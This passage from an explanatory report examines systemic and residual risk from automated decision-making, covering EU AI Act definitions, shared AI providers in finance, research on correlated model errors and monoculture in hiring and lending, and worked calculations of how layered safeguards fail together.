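# Limits of Institutional Safeguards Against Systemic Risk from Automated Decision-Making

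## What systemic risk and residual risk mean for automated decisions

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision or to determine most of it. Tax offices, banks, employers, police forces and welfare agencies all rely on it. They also use safeguards, which are rules, checks, rights or devices meant to prevent, catch, stop or repair harmful decisions. Safeguards reduce the risk of harm but do not eliminate it, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. Some of it may be systemic risk, which is the risk that a whole system of institutions, markets or services breaks down, rather than just one part of it.

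Under this definition, a decision that a person formally signs still counts as automated if software determined most of the result. Some laws are narrower. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not cover a decision if an official really weighs the computed recommendation before approving it.

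The software takes three forms, which many systems combine. Fixed rules are instructions that programmers wrote in advance. For example, a tax office's computer sends a penalty notice to everyone whose return arrives after the deadline. If the programmers entered the wrong deadline, the computer repeats the mistake for every taxpayer it affects. A statistical model estimates an answer from patterns in past cases. A bank might use one to score a loan application based on how earlier borrowers with similar records repaid. The model tends to misjudge people who differ from those borrowers in ways the records leave out. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without needing approval for each one. An online shop's agent might read a complaint, look up the order, conclude that the customer deserves a refund and send the money. If it opens the wrong order, its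 later steps, including the payment, are based on that mistake. In a combined system, an agent may request a score from a statistical model, and a fixed rule may turn every score below a threshold into a refusal.

### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency uses software to decide 1,000,000 claims a year. Before any review or appeal, two per cent of its decisions are wrong, or 20,000 a year (about 385 a week). In some of these, the agency pays people who do not qualify, and in the others it refuses or underpays people who do.

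The 2% figure doesn't measure whether the errors happen together. If the invented agency's errors come from unrelated slips, such as misread payslips and mistyped dates of birth, they are spread across the year and the country, and an appeals office with staff for a few hundred cases a week can keep up. Suppose instead that a single faulty link to the tax authority's records causes all 20,000 errors in one week of March, and that all of them are refusals. The annual error rate is still 2%, but the harm is of a different kind. The appeals office may receive a year's work at once, rents go unpaid across the same towns in the same month, and local charities run out of emergency money when many people need it at once.

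### Where the idea of systemic risk comes from

Economists developed the concept of systemic risk for banks. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, defined it as the chance that an entire system breaks down, not only some of its "individual parts or components". They identified correlated failures of many banks, in one country or several, as the sign of such a breakdown. They also found that economists used the term for quite different mechanisms.

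A big shock hits most of the economy at nearly the same time. A chain reaction can start with a loss at only one bank. If Bank A defaults on a payment to Bank B and the loss exceeds B's capital, B defaults on Bank C, and so on. A common shock can spread even if the banks owe each other nothing. When one bank fails, depositors and lenders look for other banks with similar investments. They cannot quickly tell which of those are sound, so they withdraw their money from all of them before finding out, and sound banks can run short of cash.

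Kaufman and Scott judged that, at least in the short term, common shocks are more frequent than the chain reactions people usually picture. One of their cases is Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States when it failed in 1984. Nearly 2,300 other banks held deposits with it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer protected every creditor, so no bank lost anything. Staff of a congressional committee calculated that if creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, 27 banks would have become insolvent. At ten cents on the dollar, none would have, because the other banks had kept their exposures small relative to their capital. This evidence comes from one country before the 2008 crisis and does not show that chain reactions are harmless, but it does show that connections bring a system down only if losses also exceed what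 each link can absorb.

Software can produce the same patterns. If the invented agency wrongly marks a claimant as a fraudster, and the housing office's system treats that mark as grounds for eviction, the error has passed down a chain. The two offices can also fail together with no link between them if they bought a model with the same flaw. This is an instance of monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make the same errors. The equivalent of a bank run can occur when one agency's fault becomes public and others with similar software cannot tell at once whether theirs is sound. Ministers may then order all of them to switch it off, including working systems.

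After 2008, definitions of systemic risk gave more prominence to the chain of losses. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) credits the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz with refining the definition to centre on successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Kaufman had used nearly the same wording in 1995, so the refinement was smaller than it looks. Schwarcz himself emphasised the far end of the chain, where capital becomes scarce or expensive for ordinary businesses.

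European law also defines systemic risk by its consequences and leaves the mechanism open. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system as a whole, ranks the dangers to it, and issues warnings and recommendations. The regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy and the functioning of the internal market. The same article adds that any type of financial firm, market or infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree. This is sensible, but it gives little help to an official deciding which firms to watch first. *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, a chapter written six years after Kaufman and Scott's paper, examined whether regulators could use the term to identify systemically important firms in advance, and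 found it still "vague and amorphous".

Finance has balance sheets to measure, but in other fields the concept of systemic risk has to be based on what people depend on. Castellano, in *Don't Call It a Failure*, follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in describing a systemic risk as the possibility that one event cascades until services essential to society fail. Such services include income support, courts, hospitals and payment systems.

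### When many harms become a systemic one

Hacker and colleagues drew on definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to propose four criteria for systemic risk from AI and online platforms. The first is scale and scope, meaning that the harm reaches a large part of the system. The second is collective harm, which is damage to a shared function or institution that exceeds the sum of the injuries to individuals. The third is potential irreversibility, and the fourth is complexity, meaning connections that let a failure cascade and prevent anyone from fully predicting its course.

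They also distinguish four levels at which the harm can arise. At the single-model level, many services build on one model, so its bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation. At the multi-model level, institutions run separate models that fail together because their developers used similar data or designs. In financial markets, such models can react in the same way and amplify a swing in prices. At the model-platform level, a platform spreads what a model produces, as when Grok, a chatbot integrated into the social network X, generated large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent. At the model-institution level, a public body or a bank builds the model into its own procedures, as when predictive policing software directs police resources according to biased historical records and so entrenches the bias. The invented agency belongs at this last level, and also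 at the single-model level if other agencies buy the same product.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, falsely connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children, which harmed him gravely. Hacker and colleagues hold that such cases may not amount to a systemic risk if they remain exceptional, because the false statement can be corrected and everyone else's sources of information still work. In their view, the risk becomes systemic when language models mass-produce plausible falsehoods, because people then cannot tell which sources to trust, courts have reason to doubt the evidence before them, and correcting any one falsehood does little to restore confidence in the rest.

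Discrimination follows the same pattern. A single biased output is wrong, but its effects are limited. If a model trained on skewed data repeats the bias across millions of interactions, members of the affected group face it when they apply for jobs, flats and loans. Each refusal makes the next more likely, since a person without a job, for example, is a worse credit risk. A later apology or model update does not restore the years of work, housing and credit they lost.

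A case needs more than a large number of errors to count as systemic. A million wrong birthdays would meet the criterion of scale, but institutions could still do their work, and correcting the file would fix each error. Collective harm matters most in these examples, and it is also the hardest criterion to measure. Hacker and colleagues set no threshold for scale and give no rule for a case that meets two criteria and fails two. They also classify the climate effects of AI as systemic, which broadens the term to mean almost any very large harm. Kaufman and Scott's narrower test is useful here. It involves naming the system and its function, then checking whether the system still performs that function. The invented agency's function is to get support to the people entitled to it in time for them to pay for food and rent. Twenty thousand scattered errors would still let it do this for nearly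 everyone, but the week of refusals in March might not.

### What safeguards do to risk

Risk, in the usual legal and engineering sense, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Residual risk has the same two parts, and a safeguard may reduce one of them and leave the other as it was. Institutions mainly use six kinds:

- Testing runs the software on cases with known answers before it decides real ones.
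- Human review places a person between the software's output and the final decision.
- An audit examines past decisions for errors and for patterns among the errors.
- An appeal lets the affected person demand a fresh decision.
- An emergency stop halts the system, either on someone's order or through a circuit breaker, a preset limit that pauses the system automatically when activity crosses it.
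- A prohibition forbids a use altogether.

Testing and human review reduce the number of wrong decisions that take effect. Appeals do not reduce that number, but they shorten the harm for people who appeal. An emergency stop would not prevent the first wrong refusal in the invented agency's bad week, but it might prevent the last 15,000. Even a prohibition leaves some risk, because if the invented agency may not use software, clerks will decide the 1,000,000 claims more slowly and make errors of their own.

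A safeguard can also work well against individual errors and poorly against systemic ones. A reviewer who opens one file at a time may catch a misread payslip. But when a refusal rests on the faulty tax record, the same reviewer will probably check it against that record and miss the error. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts or safeguards fail at once for the same reason. An institution therefore cannot infer its systemic risk from its track record on ordinary cases, however long and good.

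Any estimate of residual risk will also leave some of it out, because auditors count only the kinds of error they know to look for. If the invented agency's auditors compare decisions with the documents in the file, they will find wrong sums and missed deadlines, but not applications that the software discarded before a file existed.

### The EU's AI Act

Law has begun to use both concepts. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets common rules for AI across the member states, and its three main categories are prohibited uses, high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act does not cover all automated decision-making. Under the European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), an AI system is one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Statistical models and AI agents both do that. Software that only executes rules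 written by its programmers is hard to fit within this definition, although it can refuse 20,000 people just as quickly.

Article 5 lists the prohibited uses. High-risk systems are lawful, but their providers and users must meet duties such as the risk management that Article 9 requires. Some of these systems are components of products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. Others stand alone and are used in fields listed in Annex III, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and eligibility for public benefits. If the invented agency were in the EU and used a statistical model to decide claims, the model would count as high-risk under Annex III.

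The Act uses the phrase "systemic risk" in a different part, which concerns general-purpose models. These models can perform many tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

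Hacker and colleagues object that the Act locates systemic risk in the capabilities of a single component, whereas research on finance locates it in the interactions between institutions. The Act's definition can therefore exclude a modest model deep inside critical infrastructure and include a very large model that hardly anyone relies on. False statements by language models are hard to call a risk "specific" to the most advanced models, because newer models make fewer of them, yet a more fluent model may mislead people more effectively when it does err. A model can also lose its classification when a stronger one appears, because it may no longer rank among the most advanced, even if just as many people depend on it.

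The Act partly addresses this objection by letting the Commission, the EU's executive, also designate models with equivalent impact, and most of the criteria the Commission must consider have nothing to do with computing power. A numerical threshold also lets companies know whether the duties apply to them and spares small ones the cost of compliance. Hacker and colleagues accept those as good reasons for limiting who bears the duties, but they object that the Act presents a choice about enforcement as a definition of the risk. This matters in practice for an agency that decides benefit claims, because the systemic-risk duties bind the company that supplies the general-purpose model, and that company can see little of how a welfare office, a housing office and a tax authority depend on one another.

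The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also changed the Act's timetable, because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements that companies needed to comply were late. The National Law Review gives the regulation's date of entry into force as 27 July 2026 and describes the delay for stand-alone high-risk systems as its most significant change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the later dates for systems inside products. The law firm Abreu Advogados, in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), notes two new prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

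| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses, original list | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Prohibited uses, two additions | none | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems, stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also gives public agencies a way to find bias, a kind of error they could otherwise miss. Organisations that use AI systems may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. In explaining the change, the European Union cites scoring tools for permits and licences that can in effect shut certain groups out of public services. The permission is subject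 to strict conditions and does not require agencies to look for bias.

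## Finding where one failure can spread through many institutions

A failure spreads through what decisions have in common, such as a data feed, a model or a cloud service. To find out how exposed it is, an institution therefore has to write down what each of its decisions depends on.

### Mapping what each decision depends on

Starting from the decisions works best, because an inventory of computer systems seldom shows who loses their income when one of them fails. The invented benefits agency would list every decision that changes what a claimant receives: whether the person qualifies, how much to pay, whether to suspend payments on suspicion of fraud, and whether to reclaim an overpayment. For each type of decision, it would record how many it makes and how long a claimant can manage if the decision is late, which may be a week for someone without savings.

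The agency then lists the models, data sources, suppliers and cloud services (rented computers that run the software) behind each decision, including those not named in the contract. A company that sells an eligibility model may have built it on another company's language model, which runs on a third company's cloud service, and the agency depends on all of them. If a supplier will not say what its product relies on, the agency should write "unknown" rather than guess.

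Next it marks the components that stand behind several decisions or that other institutions also use. Last, it estimates how long it would take to replace each component and compares that with how long claimants can wait. Part of the invented agency's map might look like this:

| Component | Decisions that depend on it | Other known users | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax authority's income records | eligibility, amount, fraud suspicion | housing office | no substitute |
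| Eligibility model | eligibility | unknown | nine months |
| Language model that reads claimants' documents | eligibility, amount | unknown | one month |
| Cloud service | all | tax authority | one year |

The hypothetical agency decides about 83,000 claims a month, so losing the language model for a month would leave that many people waiting unless clerks can read the documents themselves. The tax records are a worse problem because a wrong entry can stop a person's benefit and also count against them at the housing office, and nobody else holds the same information.

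The map should treat a component that stops working separately from one that keeps running but gives wrong results. Staff notice a stoppage at once, and switching to a standby supplier can end it. Wrong results may go unnoticed for months, and a second supplier that uses the same tax records will repeat them. Safeguards that rely on those records also belong on the map, because errors in the records will affect them too.

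A firm can only guess how long it would take to replace a supplier until someone tries it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain, surveyed 196 firms about their use of AI. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that firms rated many of their cloud suppliers as highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

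Institutions that rely on the same AI model may get little warning before they lose it. In June 2026 a United States export-control directive covered two advanced AI models, and their provider suspended access. European users lost both models abruptly, according to a speech by Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. They regained one after some weeks, but the other remained open only to organisations that the US administration had vetted. Neither model had broken down, so an agency that had planned only for technical faults would have been unprepared.

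### What an institution cannot see from its own position

The invented agency cannot fill in the two "unknown" cells by itself. The supplier of the eligibility model knows which other agencies bought it, but may keep its client list confidential. The company behind the language model knows its direct customers but may not know what they resell. No contract records whether two competing products make the same mistakes, so somebody has to run the same cases through both to find out.

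Sometimes only the person affected by the decisions sees the pattern. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another, each aware only of its own decision. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition.

A regulator can see more if the law lets it collect information from every institution. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to supervisors, who can then look for suppliers that appear in several registers. The Act also lets the European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets directly oversee the technology suppliers that they designate as critical. Raconteur's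 *Banking on AI resilience* describes a similar British regime for critical third parties, which gives regulators direct oversight of companies whose disruption could affect several financial institutions. These arrangements cover only finance. A national audit office would be a natural body to compare the separate maps of dependencies from a benefits agency, a housing office and a tax authority.

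Even a complete register does not record the errors that systems make. The European Systemic Risk Board, or ESRB (2025), put difficulty of monitoring first among the features of AI that can worsen systemic risk, because complex systems are hard for both users and authorities to oversee. A supervisor could partly overcome this difficulty by sending the same test cases to every institution and comparing the wrong answers. Researchers have done roughly that with language models, as described below.

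### Shared providers in European finance

The ECB examines this problem for banks and asset managers in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a wider study of how AI affects financial stability. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study drew on surveys and on evidence from banks and investment funds, and found that institutions can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. For example, a bank that scores loans and a fund that researches shares would look unrelated on a map organised by task, but if both rely on one provider's model, both may lose it at the same time.

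Weistroffer's study also covers exposure outside finance. A bank that uses no AI may have lent to companies whose business AI is changing, and those companies may depend on the same few model and cloud providers. The study recommends stronger oversight of critical providers and better data on who uses AI and how. The request for data suggests that the central bank does not yet have complete information about these dependencies either. According to the study, existing surveys differ too much in their questions and definitions to be compared directly.

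In the British survey, the three largest cloud providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships that firms reported, and the three largest sellers of access to AI models accounted for 54%. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that mattered most to the firms. These figures are counts of relationships, so they don't show how much business would stop if one provider failed.

Concentration has advantages too. Income Magazine's *BCE*, a Romanian account of a Reuters report on the ECB's findings, attributes about a third of cyber incidents at euro area banks between early 2025 and September 2026 to outside providers. The ECB still thought outsourcing to large providers could make banks more resilient, because they often have privileged access to the newest models and the expertise to keep systems running. A bank that moves from a mediocre local supplier to an excellent global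 one may well fail less often, but when it does fail, its competitors are more likely to fail at the same time.

### Ten lenders with the same error rate

A shared model can do harm even while it works exactly as its makers intended, because many institutions then make the same mistakes about the same people. This risk differs from the usual worry about a shared provider, which is that its service will stop.

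Suppose that ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants (people who would repay), and that 1,000 good applicants each apply to all ten. The lenders receive 10,000 applications and make about 1,000 wrong refusals. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly refuse the same person is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. About 65% of the applicants will be wrongly refused at least once, but practically all of them will get a loan. If the lenders share a model, the same 100 people receive all 1,000 refusals and cannot get a loan from any of the ten, while the other 900 are never wrongly refused. An auditor who examines only one lender finds a 10% error rate in both cases.

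Real cases fall between these extremes, and even a little sharing can change the result. If a common flaw makes all ten lenders refuse the same 1% of good applicants, and their other errors are independent, with each lender's total error rate still at 10%, then ten of the 1,000 applicants get ten refusals. That is a hundred million times the rate under full independence, although nine-tenths of each lender's errors are still independent of the other lenders' errors.

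Hedden and Raghavan dispute the conclusion people usually draw from such examples. Their main case is hiring, where the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If every firm uses the same ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up, so rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by all. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

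Hedden and Raghavan make a similar argument about groups. A single algorithm is more likely to place a group in the bottom 10% than 90 algorithms are to all do so. But with 90 algorithms, a candidate can also miss out without being near the bottom of any list, for example by coming second on all of them while each firm hires a different favourite. Which arrangement is more likely to shut out a whole group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If each has an extreme bias against some group, sharing one is worse. If none does, a shared algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture of algorithms still might. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all outcomes come from one ranking.

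This argument is persuasive for jobs, but it applies poorly to decisions that have a threshold instead of a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan themselves note that under a fixed threshold, more people are accepted when the algorithms differ. A lender can usually make another loan if another good applicant appears. The hypothetical benefits agency has to pay everyone who qualifies, so wrongly refusing one claimant does not free a place for someone else.

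### Why a more accurate shared model can make decisions worse

Even when the number of places is fixed, a shared model can change who gets them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that the choices can get worse overall although the model is better than the people it replaces. (Raghavan is thus an author of both the best-known case against monoculture and one of the more sceptical replies to it.)

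A small invented example shows the mechanism. Two employers each hire one person from the same three candidates, one of whom is much stronger than the other two. A recruiter who reads the applications ranks her first 50% of the time and last otherwise. A computer model ranks her first 70% of the time and last otherwise. Each employer is equally likely to choose first.

If both employers have their own recruiter, the strong candidate goes unhired only when both recruiters miss her, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. One of the employers gets her in the other 75%, so each has a 37.5% chance. Now one employer switches to the model. Half the time it chooses first and gets her with a probability of 70%. Otherwise it chooses second, and gets her only if the rival's recruiter missed her and the model does not, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. Its average chance rises to 52.5%.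 The other combinations follow in the same way:

| An employer's chance of hiring the strong candidate | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| It uses a recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| It uses the model | 52.5% | 35% |

The model is the better choice for each employer whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring the strong candidate, down from 37.5% when both used recruiters, and her chance of getting either job falls from 75% to 70%. These chances fall because the model misses her for both employers at once, whereas a second recruiter still had an even chance of noticing her when the first missed her.

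Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for a much wider range of candidates and errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises the finding as showing that shared scoring rules can look best to each decision-maker yet lower overall welfare through correlated failures. This can happen without a breakdown or outside shock, but the loss depends on the size of the model's advantage. In the invented example, the loss disappears once the model identifies the strong candidate more than 75% of the time, because one very good judgement is then better than two mediocre ones.

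Hedden and Raghavan accept that this kind of objection has force. Several different algorithms together contain more information than one of similar quality, and a single algorithm tends to favour familiar types of candidate, so employers learn little about the rest. They answer that all firms could share an ensemble, a single system that combines the algorithms and could perform at least as well as the separate ones, but they doubt whether anyone could organise this in practice. If the ensemble stopped working, every firm would lose it at once, a systemic risk that their comparison of decision quality does not cover.

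### How often models make the same mistakes

Institutions could try to avoid a monoculture by buying models from different companies, but this helps only if those models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using the recorded answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong option. They left out questions that either model got right because two good models will naturally agree on right answers.

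| Collection of test results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they knew it, design. An agency that switches to a rival supplier's best model may therefore improve its accuracy while making its remaining errors more like those of other institutions. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Comparing errors can thus reveal possible dependencies that no contract mentions.

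Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions, in which each firm invited the top quarter of applicants to an interview. If 20 firms each chose a quarter of applicants at random, only 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%, of applicants would receive no invitation. If all 20 used the same ranking, 75% would receive none. When each firm picked one of the available language models at random, about 20% received none. Using a mixture of models removed most of the exclusion that a single ranking would cause, but left far more than random choices would. Some of the remaining exclusion is legitimate, because competent recruiters would agree that certain applicants do not suit the job.

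Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, examined who gets left out. They gave ten models, each from a different provider, pairs of invented candidates for vacancies in 76 occupations. In each pair, they changed one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age, and kept the skills and work history the same. They tested two versions of each model: the base version, trained only to predict text, and the post-trained version, trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers.

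Post-training made the models better at picking candidates for their skills and also made their choices more alike. The share of candidates whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, it ranged from 12.2% for the least affected demographic group to 21.7% for the most affected. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the overall agreement to skills and qualifications, so the rise partly reflects better judgement. The gap between groups is harder to justify, because candidates in different groups had the same skills. The gap came mainly from age: post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than base models to choose older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models.

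For comparison, Bone and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which American employers were 2.1% less likely to call back black applicants than white ones. The gap differed greatly between employers, so an applicant could escape some of the bias by applying elsewhere. All ten models in the hiring study were small enough to run on a single processor, so the study's percentages may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

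A third kind of test compares models' forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors move exactly together. Excluding questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data made almost no difference.

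A correlation this high removes most of the benefit of asking several models. If *k* forecasts have errors with equal variance and a pairwise correlation of *r*, averaging them reduces error variance as much as averaging *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, that is about 1.2 independent forecasts.

Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth as events unfolded. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence. The forecasters were also considerably more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy them. Spiro's models are now well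 behind the best available, so the exact figure of 0.77 may not hold for current ones.

### What counts as too much agreement

A weakness of the forecasting figure is that forecasters' errors would be somewhat correlated even if they had never influenced each other, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens. In general, we can call agreement excessive only by comparing it with how much agreement we should expect.

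Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed how much depends on that choice. They returned to the two sources of multiple-choice results that Kim and colleagues had used, Helm and Hugging Face, but accounted for some questions being harder than others. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing and predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Two pupils can both fail the hardest questions in an exam without one having copied from the other. Once difficulty was included, most of the apparent excess agreement between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

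The same researchers then found a reason to distrust this reassuring result. Nobody knows in advance which questions are hard, so the method infers difficulty from how many models fail. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between them nearly vanished, although the models probably share much of their design and training. This happened because any question they all failed counted as hard. As the researchers added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. Jo and colleagues could not say whether the Helm models err independently or are all so alike that the method cannot detect their correlation. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

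The baseline makes no difference to somebody wrongly refused by ten lenders. The systemic harm depends on how often all the lenders fail together, which can be counted directly. The dispute over the baseline matters when an institution decides how to respond. If every model misjudges a claim because the documents are ambiguous, a second supplier's model will misjudge it too, and phoning the claimant would do more good. If the models fail because their developers trained them in similar ways, a differently built model or an experienced clerk may get it right. An institution can test for this by checking whether any other method succeeds on the cases where all the models failed.

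### Whether developers can train models to fail differently

Competing institutions often have to train their models on the same data because no other data exist. Cohen and colleagues asked whether a developer with only one dataset can still produce several accurate models that rarely all misjudge the same person. Their work is mathematical and concerns yes-or-no decisions.

Training models on separate datasets makes it less likely that they all misjudge the same person. If a model misjudges a certain person with probability *q*, then *k* models trained on independent datasets all misjudge that person with probability *q<sup>k</sup>*. For a *q* of 20% and five models, this is about 0.03%. If the models share one dataset, the probability depends on the cause of the error. Training involves random choices, such as the model's starting values. Retraining with new random choices may correct a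 mistake caused by an unlucky choice, but it will not help if the dataset contains nobody like the person being judged.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case of this second situation, pushing the probability that all the models fail on a person below a target γ requires a dataset larger by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). They explain this limit using a rare group of qualified people. If the group makes up one in 1,000 of the population and the developer has 1,000 records, the chance that the records include no member of the group is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 37%. If the records include none, all the models may reject every member, however many models the developer trains on them. The chance of missing the group falls to 0.7% with 5,000 records and 0.09% with 7,000.

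They also proved a positive result for training methods that are *replicable*, meaning that two runs with the same random choices on different samples from the same population will nearly always produce exactly the same model. Because the sample hardly affects the model, most errors must come from the random choices, which a developer can redraw as often as needed to get different models. The probability that all the models fail on a person then shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows, at a rate that depends on how often one model fails on that person and on how replicable the method is.

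Both results assume that the records are a random sample of the people the models will score. Lenders rarely have such a sample, because they know whether their borrowers repaid but not whether the people they refused would have. If every lender has always refused a certain group, pooling more years of records will add no data on whether its members repay, and lenders can get that data only by lending to some of them.

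## Calculating the risk that layered safeguards leave

Institutions usually put several safeguards behind a model and expect each one to catch what the others miss. This works less well when the safeguards fail on the same cases, just as ten lenders do more harm when they all refuse the same people.

### Three safeguards and 20,000 errors

Suppose the invented benefits agency has three safeguards against its 20,000 wrong decisions a year. A data check compares each decision with other records, a human reviewer reads the file, and the claimant can appeal. Each catches 90% of the errors that reach it, so the data check leaves 2,000 errors, the reviewer leaves 200 and appeals leave 20. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently, so their miss rates multiply as the ten lenders' error rates did. The share of errors that gets past all three is then 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or one in 1,000. *Data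 Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same calculation for layers of defence against attacks on AI systems.

Now suppose that 10% of the errors are of a kind that all three safeguards miss. For example, the tax authority's record may show somebody else's wages, and the data check, the reviewer and the appeals officer may all trust that record. All 2,000 of these errors get through. Each safeguard still catches 90% of the other errors that reach it, so 18 of the remaining 18,000 also get through. The total is 2,018, about a hundred times the first answer.

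| Safeguard | Errors that reach it | Errors it catches | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data check | 20,000 | 16,200 | 81% | 3,800 |
| Human review | 3,800 | 1,620 | 43% | 2,180 |
| Appeal | 2,180 | 162 | 7% | 2,018 |

All three safeguards are equally good at catching ordinary errors. The appeals office looks nearly useless only because the earlier safeguards have already removed most of what it could catch. A manager who saw the 7% might retrain the office's staff, but this would do nothing about the 2,000 errors that are based on a false record.

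Raising every safeguard from 90% to 99% cuts the ordinary errors that get through from 18 a year to about one in 50 years, but the total number of errors that get through is still 2,000 a year. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind instead, at 90%, would catch 16 more errors a year. A fourth check that used different information, such as a phone call to the employer, would leave 1,009 if it caught only half the errors that reached it. Similarly, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues that researchers trying to prevent AI systems from causing harm should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often.

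The agency could easily overlook the shared errors when it tests its safeguards. If staff plant mistakes that they already know about, each safeguard may catch 90% of them, and multiplying the miss rates gives the reassuring total of 20. A better test follows the same errors through all three safeguards, but it takes a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one error in 1,000 gets through, the agency would have to plant about 3,000 and see every one caught. The planted errors would also have to resemble the real ones, including kinds that nobody has thought of. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot confirm the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail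 independently at such rates.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers face the same problem when they install two pressure sensors or three pumps in case one breaks. The usual method for estimating common-cause failure is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, it splits a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a shared part:

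λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the fraction of the component's failures that come from a cause that disables all its duplicates too. The same split works for safeguards. If each of *k* safeguards misses an error with probability *q*, the probability that all of them miss it is approximately

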